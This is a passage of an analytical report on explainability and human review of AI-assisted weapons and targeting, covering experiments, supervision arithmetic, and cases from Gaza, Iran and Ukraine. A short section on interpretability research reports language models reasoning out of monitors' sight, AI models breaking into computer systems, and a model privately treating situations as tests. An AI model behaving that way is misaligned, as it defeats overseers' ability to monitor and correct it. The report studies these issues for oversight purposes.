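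Post-hoc explanations seem to avoid these costs, because an army can keep its accurate model. A widely used method called LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, would treat the drilling truck roughly as follows:

1. Divide the picture into patches.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a different random selection of patches greyed out, and record the model's score for each copy.
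3. Find the weighted sum of visible patches that best predicts those scores.
4. Highlight the patches with the largest weights.

If greying out the mast always lowers the score a lot, the mast gets a large weight and is highlighted. Other methods produce a heat map by calculating how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Methods that explain a model's answers can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately used pictures in which every wolf stood in snow to train a model to tell wolves from huskies. Ten of 27 students said they trusted the model after seeing examples of its answers, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow.

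Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model did would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. LIME's weighted sum only approximates the model near one picture, and the photographs with grey holes that LIME uses to calculate it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

A heat map also marks part of a picture without showing how the model used it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats Rudin's example of two nearly identical heat maps of the same dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Similarly, a heat map could highlight the mast on the drilling truck whether the model was scoring the truck as a launcher or as a drilling rig. An officer might take the highlighted mast as a good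 reason to fire.

Some heat maps barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in neural networks with random ones. Several popular methods still produced much the same heat maps, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects.

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps somebody make a better decision. DARPA's programme tested this on an unusually large scale. Its teams compared people with and without explanations, measuring their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted it appropriately. According to Turek, 12,700 people took part, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

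People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was difficult enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. But interpreting an explanation took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. Turek gives no figures for the size of these effects, and most of the participants were probably neither soldiers nor under fire.

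The programme also tried explaining by example. Radiologists saw X-rays chosen to show why software had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the software's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Being able to predict an autonomous weapon's mistakes would be valuable to its commander, who could then keep it away from places where it is likely to make them.

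The fact that people like an explanation is, on its own, weak evidence that it helps them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people matched scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought it helped, but they made worse decisions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether people could work out a software agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With one kind, the more confident people were, the less often they were right.

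Other research casts doubt on DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations that used rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones. In one comparison, people with explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's confidence score. The review adds that results in this field are often inconsistent, mainly because researchers measure different things in different ways.

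Both findings could be true, because an explanation's effect depends on whether it exposes the mistake. In the invented attack, a heat map centred on the tyre tracks would have given the operator a reason to press the abort key, while one centred on the mast would have reassured them. A heat map that misdescribes the model could do harm even when the model is right. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of software that recognizes activities in video, found that inaccurate explanations can lead to mistrust and worse performance.

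### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get past such approximations by working out what a neural network computes internally. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a whole network and describe how every component contributes, but two leading teams have moved away from it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from this aim to solving particular safety problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, whose team now gives priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

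One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer language models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which people have partly relied on to monitor them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Greater capability has recently made at least one kind of oversight harder in language models.

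Another reason is that AI models have broken into real computer systems, and investigators want to know why the models did so. An inquiry into an autonomous weapon's mistake would need similar information about the weapon. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that may help. One copy of a language model turns the numbers inside the original model into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

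In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. An investigator would have to do the same. If engineers can replay an attack exactly, they can recover the internal numbers from the replay, so the weapon's recorder does not need to store them.

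*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the research company Goodfire, gives a more optimistic view of image models, which are closer to what a camera-guided munition uses. It re-examines InceptionV1, an older network. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer, and a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas to save space.

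Cammarata blames faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help networks learn better, so in this case performance and ease of interpretation improved together, contrary to what DARPA's graph would suggest. Cammarata presents this explanation as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to only partly explains why thousands of them together produced a score of 0.91.

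### Is a predictable weapon good enough?

Wood argues that soldiers often do not need explanations. Many autonomous weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles and close-in guns, contain no AI. A soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without being able to explain each of its decisions. Wood adds that some opaque systems are used for jobs where they are unlikely to attack the wrong target, such as dogfighting between jets.

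For more complex weapons, Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair the weapons. When a weapon is unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations during an attack, and reading them beforehand does not help much because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will meet or from what angle. Even with a supervisor, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and a long one takes too much time and may require training in computer science. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and put poorly trained people in charge of the weapon.

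Wood instead wants thorough testing and a trained handler for each weapon or small group of weapons, like a soldier who handles a combat dog. A good handler knows when the dog is likely to misbehave, even though nobody can read its mind. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog called Buddy and doubts that a written explanation would let a stranger do the same.

Wood's example of the Vincennes and Hawley's account of Patriot support much of this. But the comparison with dogs works less well for a munition that flies once and destroys itself, since its handler can't get to know it over months of work. The handler could learn from other copies with the same software, until an update changes all of them at once. Using handlers would also take more people than an army wants if its aim is for one person to supervise many weapons.

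The bigger difficulty is that tests may not cover battlefield conditions. Wood concedes that no training can include every situation from every angle in every kind of weather. Kwik and Van Engers cite the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who argue that for complex tasks nobody can list all the situations in which a system may fail.

If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Ten kinds of civilian vehicle, five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three camera angles make 600 combinations. Testing each of them to that standard would take 1.8 million trials. Simulations could supply many of these trials, but they would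 cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

Kwik and Van Engers note that IHL does not demand perfection, and they suggest that states discuss what numerical standard of reliability an opaque weapon should meet. Such a standard would be useful, but the enemy will look for conditions that the weapon's tests left out.

Interpretability can make testing more efficient by showing engineers where to look. Testing the pneumonia model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake about asthma, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often. Doctors found the mistake because they could read the model. Similarly, an engineer who could read the munition's model might have thought to test it on drilling trucks, cranes and fire engines before any of them turned up in a trial. With an opaque model, engineers could have got a similar but less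 reliable hint by erasing parts of test pictures.

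## How many machines or targets can a person supervise?

Armed forces want one person to supervise many weapons, or to approve many targets a day, because trained people are scarce and expensive. How many one person can manage depends mostly on what the job requires. In field trials one commander directed more than a hundred robots, while in one simulation four vehicles were too many for one operator. Supervision is of little use unless the supervisor catches mistakes. Psychologists have tested how well people do this when a computer recommends a plan.

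### Showing people a planner's reasons

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people play the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended a first-choice plan and a fallback. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

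Participants did eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the plan. The next added reasons, such as the speed of the chosen vehicle. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports the results in the first two columns below. The last column combines them in the ratio of five correct plans to three wrong ones.

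| Display | Accepted a correct plan | Rejected a wrong plan | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The fuller displays did not slow people's decisions or increase their workload. The planner alone would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions, and people did better than that with every display.

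But the task favoured the participants, who could catch the planner's mistakes because they had information it had not taken into account. In the invented attack, the operator sees mostly the munition's camera feed, and would need another source, such as a map of drilling sites, to have the same advantage. Each participant also saw only three wrong plans per display.

Later experiments found that reasons help, but had mixed results on whether they help people reject bad advice. In one study that Bhaskara reviews, people guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. They accepted fewer bad suggestions when the software gave its reason, such as dense fog ahead. The improvement disappeared when it also gave the age of the fog report.

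A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments in which students choose between two unmanned vehicles, usually within 30 seconds. Software recommends one, and a fuller display shows how it calculated each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility to others. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students with software that was right 75 per cent of the time. The fuller display made them faster and more accurate, and they found the work easier.

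Some of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall benefit. When the software was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

The group's next paper, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), reports weaker results. Its two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, found no significant improvement in the students' ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first experiment, the fuller display raised the share of good advice they accepted from 88 to 92 per cent, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. When students could choose their display, they asked for the fuller one on only about two missions in five, and in the second experiment almost a quarter never asked for it.

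Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display made people more accurate, but only because they accepted more good advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, more information made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

These results may conflict with Mercado's because the mistakes were of a different type. The Australian software sometimes left a relevant factor, such as rain, out of its calculation, so people had to notice that a symbol on the map was missing from the chart. Mercado's fullest display showed people what to doubt. Mercado's planner was also wrong more often, which may have kept people suspicious.

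van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found a benefit overall that varied with the task. That is encouraging for people who use software to plan missions. It is less encouraging for oversight of weapons, which depends on people rejecting bad recommendations. The Australian participants were also students who faced no danger and had up to half a minute for each decision.

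### Fan-out

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can run with a measure called fan-out. It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 270 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes 30 seconds. Fan-out is then 270/30 + 1 = 10. The operator spends 30 seconds instructing the first drone and the next 270 seconds instructing nine others, then returns to the first just as it needs a new instruction. If each instruction took a minute, the operator could manage only five drones.

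Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that engineers can increase neglect time by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next point where it needs help. This sacrifices performance to make supervision easier. They also warn that interaction time grows with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

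The fan-out formula tends to overestimate how many robots a person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models did so in its study. The paper separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example distrusts the drones and checks each one after two minutes, fan-out falls from ten to five. An earlier paper, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, used mathematics and simulation and found that the largest possible team was always at least as big as fan-out. The two results may differ because real operators misjudge when a robot needs them.

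Fan-out also assumes that a robot can wait until the operator is free. If all ten drones need the operator at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes. That may be acceptable for a drone that circles until it gets an instruction, but not for one that will attack in eleven seconds unless somebody stops it.

Suppose each drone finds a possible target once every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the operator needs the full eleven seconds to judge it. With ten drones, another alert would arrive during those eleven seconds about 15 per cent of the time; with a hundred, about 84 per cent. The real figures would probably be higher, because several drones over the same road would see the same truck. An operator supervising a hundred such weapons would need them to hold fire until somebody answers each alert, or would have to rely on limits set before launch.

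### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of small ground robots and drones at US Army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used wearable sensors to study the swarm commanders' workload. Adams told Mobility Engineering, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

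Commanders chose tactics, such as surrounding a building, rather than steering the robots themselves. The software assigned robots to each tactic and planned their routes. Adams told DroneDJ that no single person could drive that many vehicles.

The commanders also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the programme divided the work among a commander, an operator, an engineer who watched the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. A claim that one person can supervise a hundred robots may therefore leave out several people who helped.

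The trials are good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots towards a goal. But they used no live weapons and did not require the commander to verify that each target was lawful, so they are weak evidence that the same person could judge a hundred attacks. Even a few minutes of overload would matter if several weapons chose targets in that time.

A smaller team of machines can still overload one operator if the work is more detailed. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, particularly when the operator also had to communicate.

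The number of drones can also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy, but people did worse after jumps of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could easily report a missing drone, so the test is useful mainly as a measure of how much of a swarm a person can keep track of. The results suggest that suddenly reinforcing a swarm could briefly make its supervisor less reliable.

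### Review time and the argument from speed

A person who approves targets faces a similar limit. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, said that a new system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. One person could review 100 targets in about 33 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each, but spending 30 minutes on each would take 50 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts.

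An army can review more targets by assigning more reviewers. Seven people could spend half an hour on each of the 100 recommendations in a single day. But extra reviewers do not shorten the half-hour delay for each target.

How much the delay matters depends on the target. Patriot crews found that an incoming missile leaves no time for review. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a slow review could cost lives on the reviewer's own side. The argument from speed is much weaker for a warehouse or a headquarters, which will still be there in half an hour. People may enter the building in the meantime, which is a reason to check again just before the attack.

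Reviewers given more time also need evidence to examine. A reviewer with recent images, intercepted calls and a list of protected sites might use half an hour well, but one who has only the software's own summary would probably learn little after the first minute.

### When a veto helps

A reviewer can make a system less accurate by blocking good recommendations. Suppose a machine is right with probability p. The reviewer wrongly blocks a share v of its correct outputs and catches a share c of its errors. If blocking an error counts as being right, then the machine and reviewer together are right with probability

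p(1 − v) + (1 − p)c

Compare a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, whose reviewer catches half its errors, with one that is right 99 per cent of the time, whose reviewer catches a fifth. Both reviewers wrongly block 2 per cent of correct outputs. Out of 10,000 recommendations to attack:

| | p = 0.95, c = 0.5 | p = 0.99, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 250 | 20 |
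| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 250 | 80 |
| Correct attacks the reviewer blocks | 190 | 198 |
| All mistakes, with the reviewer | 440 | 278 |
| Accuracy with the reviewer | 95.6% | 97.2% |

The reviewer raises the first machine's accuracy from 95 to 95.6 per cent but lowers the second's from 99 to 97.2 per cent. A veto raises accuracy only if c/v is greater than p/(1 − p). Because p/(1 − p) is 19 for the first machine and 99 for the second, a reviewer must be much more discriminating to improve the accuracy of a better machine.

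In Mercado's experiment, people with the fullest display wrongly rejected 11 per cent of correct plans and caught 81 per cent of wrong ones, which raised accuracy from the planner's 62.5 per cent to 86 per cent. At the same rates, they would have lowered the accuracy of a planner that was right 95 per cent of the time to about 89 per cent. People would probably reject fewer plans from a planner that was nearly always right, but they might then miss more of its errors too.

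Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is a serious flaw in a measure for weapons. The reviewer of the second machine may leave a rocket launcher intact by blocking a correct attack, or may let the weapon hit a family's truck by missing an error. The veto prevents 20 wrong attacks but also blocks 198 correct ones, so it is worth keeping if a wrong attack is at least ten times as bad as a blocked correct one. Many people would accept that ratio for a strike that kills civilians, although a launcher left intact may later be used to kill people as well.

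An average error rate also counts an attack on an empty shed and an attack on a full school as one mistake each. And one fault, such as an out-of-date map, can produce many wrong recommendations at once, which the average will not show if the map was good everywhere else.

The example also bears on whether to give up performance for oversight. The less accurate machine has the better reviewer, but it still makes 250 wrong attacks, compared with 80 for the more accurate one. Its reviewer would have to catch 84 per cent of errors to match that. An army that chooses a simpler weapon because people can oversee it better therefore needs evidence that they will catch far more of its mistakes.

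### Who trusts the machine too much?

People may catch a smaller share of errors as machines improve, because they stop looking for them. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it is a known problem that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice trouble and step in effectively.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is most prone to automation bias. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser's competence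 was described also made a difference.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias than no course. But the participants were ordinary adults, and Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The result fits Hawley's view that Patriot crews needed deep training but does not prove it.

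### Lavender and Gospel

The first detailed public claims about how people review AI recommendations on a large scale came from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. They concern two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

The main account of Lavender is an article by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army allowed its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent were correct.

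One officer said they spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said that early in the war the army permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

If 90 per cent is right, as many as 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The check the officer described would catch an error if the target was a woman, but it would miss a man who had been given a militant's old phone. It would therefore catch only a small share of errors, however carefully it was done.

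The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. According to the military, analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the conditions of international law and Israel's own rules.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they say people did under pressure. A database can also produce a ranking that officers treat as a list of targets. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the software, the sample behind the 90 per cent figure or the records of individual approvals. It is also unclear how common 20-second reviews were, how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, and how the staff who checked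 the sample established who was really a militant.

The military has said more about Gospel. In a November 2023 statement on its website, it said that the system quickly extracts intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human researcher, with the goal of a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. Abraham claimed in an article that month that the system produced targets far faster than people could, and his sources described a "mass assassination factory".

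If the researchers' identifications always match the software's recommendations, the software may have become excellent, or the researchers may have stopped disagreeing with it. It is easy to tell which only if researchers record their own identification before they see the recommendation.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software.

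Reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. Reviewing all 13,000 would take 6,500 hours, or about a month's work for 41 full-time staff. The actual workload would be larger, because there would be more recommendations than strikes, and good analysts are hard to find, but the expense would be small for a war of that size. A lack of staff would therefore be a poor excuse for hasty review, at least of buildings that planners had known about for years.

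The case that has drawn the most attention is a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the first weeks of the war. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. According to the same article, David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision.

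Petraeus was giving an opinion and no longer speaks for the US military. The Pentagon had investigated the strike but had not published its findings by then, so the public had no official account of Maven's role. Bloomberg's claim may well be correct, but it leaves open why the school was recommended, whether anyone compared the site with recent images, and whether the reviewers had any sign that children were there.

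Even if a person made the final decision, the software may still have been at fault. On the Vincennes, people decided to fire relying on a false label. If Maven presented a school as a military site, its reviewers may have approved a target that looked lawful on the screen. They could have caught the error only with evidence from another source.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting tools in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased after the tools were introduced. The increase does not show that the software was to blame, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon set up Project Maven. Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can reduce civilian harm by making strikes more accurate, but the increase counts against the claim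 that better software will reduce harm whatever the rules are.

The war is also an imperfect test of the argument from speed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. A slower campaign might have done no better, but the 13,000 strikes in a month had not produced a decisive result that could justify weaker review. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI speeds up attacks and concludes that analysts must know when to question AI recommendations.

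### Does a recorded approval show real review?

Anyone investigating Lavender or Minab would want the log of approvals, which would record at least the reviewer's name, the recommendation, the decision and the time. Like the glass-box scheme, the log would show that somebody approved a target, but not how carefully they reviewed it.

A more detailed log could record which images the reviewer opened, whether they consulted any source other than the software, and how long they took. If an officer approved 40 targets in 13 minutes without opening any images, an investigator would have strong evidence that the officer did not review the targets at that stage.

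A long approval time doesn't necessarily mean that an officer reviewed the target carefully, because the officer may have left the file open for half an hour while dealing with something else. A 20-second approval may be reasonable if other analysts have already spent days on the target, which is roughly how the Israeli military says its process works. Investigators would therefore need those analysts' records too. Requiring a written reason for each approval might make officers think, but they could also paste in the same sentence every time.

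Rejection rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If reviewers reject 1 per cent of recommendations, the machine may be right 99 per cent of the time, or it may be right 90 per cent of the time while reviewers miss nearly all of its errors. Nobody can tell which from the log without finding out what the targets really were.

An army could measure review more directly by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airport security scanners similarly insert images of imaginary weapons into pictures of real luggage. This would estimate c, the share of errors that people catch, under normal working conditions. It would take a fair number of tests. If reviewers caught 4 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent.

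The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's real ones, or the test would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The system would also need a reliable block after the review, so that a test target that a reviewer wrongly approved could never reach a pilot or a weapon.

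## Ukraine: filmed strikes and drones without an operator link

Ukraine's armed forces collect video of more than 200,000 drone strikes a month, and analysts check it. This is probably the largest effort any army has made to record its own attacks. But jamming cuts radio links so often that Ukraine and Russia have moved towards drones that fly without one, and nobody receives video from these drones. In July 2026, one apparently killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

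### Points for filmed hits

To get credit for a strike, a crew uploads its video to Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield-management system. Delta combines drone footage, satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops into a shared picture of the front. Specialists at Brave1, a government-backed programme that connects soldiers with weapons makers, then check the video. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment in an online shop (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*).

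Some of the analysts work in an anonymous office block in Kyiv, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units were taking part. Crews have a strong reason to film. A pilot whose crew had recently hit 11 soldiers, seven motorcycles and three other vehicles told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that none of those hits would count without footage.

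The government changes the values as its needs change. Early on, a unit earned 6 points for killing a soldier and 20 for damaging a tank, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. By August 2025, destroying a tank earned 8 points and killing a drone pilot 25, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The latest change, on 4 December 2026, concerns Russia's long-range attack drones. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that short-range air-defence units will earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered model as for an ordinary piston-engine one.

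The Defence Ministry said in November 2026 that Ukrainian drones had hit more than two million targets that year. The monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. The ministry benefits from impressive numbers because it is also offering allies access to its battlefield data. But each claimed hit has a video, which is far better evidence than the US Army had for its claims about Patriot in 1991.

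Delta also supplies most of the roughly five million labelled images held by Avengers Labs, a platform for training software to recognize targets. Britain gained access to it in August 2026 and Denmark in November. Footage from piloted strikes is therefore helping to train software that could select targets without a pilot.

Delta preserves evidence for later, but it also speeds up attacks, which leaves less time for anyone to check a target first. ZN.ua's *Смертельна пастка на милю*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, puts the time between detecting a target and striking it at a few seconds.

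### What the checks leave out

According to public accounts, the analysts confirm that a drone hit something and identify what it hit. They do not have to establish that the target was destroyed, which usually requires footage from a second drone.

An analyst awarding points needs to know only whether the drone hit, which doesn't show whether the attack was lawful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a video in which a Russian soldier notices the drone when it is almost upon him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. The law forbids attacking a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender. Running away is not surrender, and the soldier may only have been panicking, but a military lawyer would want to study those frames and find out what the pilot could see.

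Points can encourage restraint if the government awards them for it. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that capturing a soldier earned a unit ten times as many points as killing one. But points can also distort decisions. A soldier told The Kyiv Independent that when strikes on infantry earned few points, some operators waited for heavier equipment to appear instead.

The archive also probably contains far more hits than misses, because crews get nothing for uploading a miss. That makes it a poor basis for estimating how often drones fail or hit the wrong thing. It has a similar weakness when used to train software. Averre lists tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones among the subjects of the labelled images, but software also needs many pictures of well-drilling trucks to learn not to attack them.

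Crews rewarded for hits may exaggerate, and the checks have missed at least one false claim, in which a brigade received credit for destroying a target that was undamaged. The brigade lost 300 points after a reassessment, and neighbouring units were then to be allowed to cross-check strike reports. This reform is sensible because neighbouring units compete for the same rewards and may have watched the same ground. But they belong to the same army, and have less reason to report another unit's strike on a civilian than its false claim about a tank.

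Checking a sample of strikes for lawfulness would be feasible. October's total comes to about 8,300 hits a day. If confirming each hit takes five minutes, that work needs about 86 people on eight-hour shifts. Having lawyers spend an hour on one strike in every hundred would take 83 hours a day, enough work for ten or eleven of them. They would miss most unlawful strikes, but a random sample would show roughly how common these were among the strikes that crews had uploaded.

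Footage can also help people outside the army that filmed it. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) investigated a Russian attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two who was cycling through Kherson in September 2024. A drone followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition, which wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch verified two videos filmed by the drone, which had appeared on Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. The long pursuit is strong evidence that the pilot had time to see who was on the bicycle.

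### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying its video back. The enemy can jam either one by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Even without jamming, hills and buildings often block the signals as the drone descends towards its target. Detectors can also pick up the drone's signal and warn the people it is approaching, and direction-finding equipment can locate the pilot.

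Engineers first dealt with this by automating the end of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently this terminal guidance was the only large-scale use of machine vision on the drones. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target. A more radical solution is to remove the link and let the software select the target as well.

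| Type of drone | Who selects the target | When people can still stop it | What video the unit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | The pilot | Until jamming or terrain cuts the link | Everything until the link fails |
| Piloted through an optical fibre | The pilot | Until impact, unless the fibre breaks | Everything until impact |
| Locked on by a pilot, then flying alone | The pilot | Until the link fails | Everything until the link fails |
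| No link | The software, within limits set before launch | Never after launch | None |

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. If one piloted drone in five hits its target, an army would need about 500 drones for 100 hits, but only 125 to 167 with autonomous navigation. The estimate deserves some caution because CSIS receives part of its funding from arms manufacturers, and figures on hit rates generally come from the companies and units that build and fly the drones. A success rate also does not show how often the drones hit something they should not have.

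The estimate is about navigation, which does not require the software to select a target. A pilot can choose the target from a distance and let the drone steer itself there. This has become easier because the range at which software can recognize a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Much of the benefit that people attribute to autonomous weapons may therefore be available while a human still selects each target.

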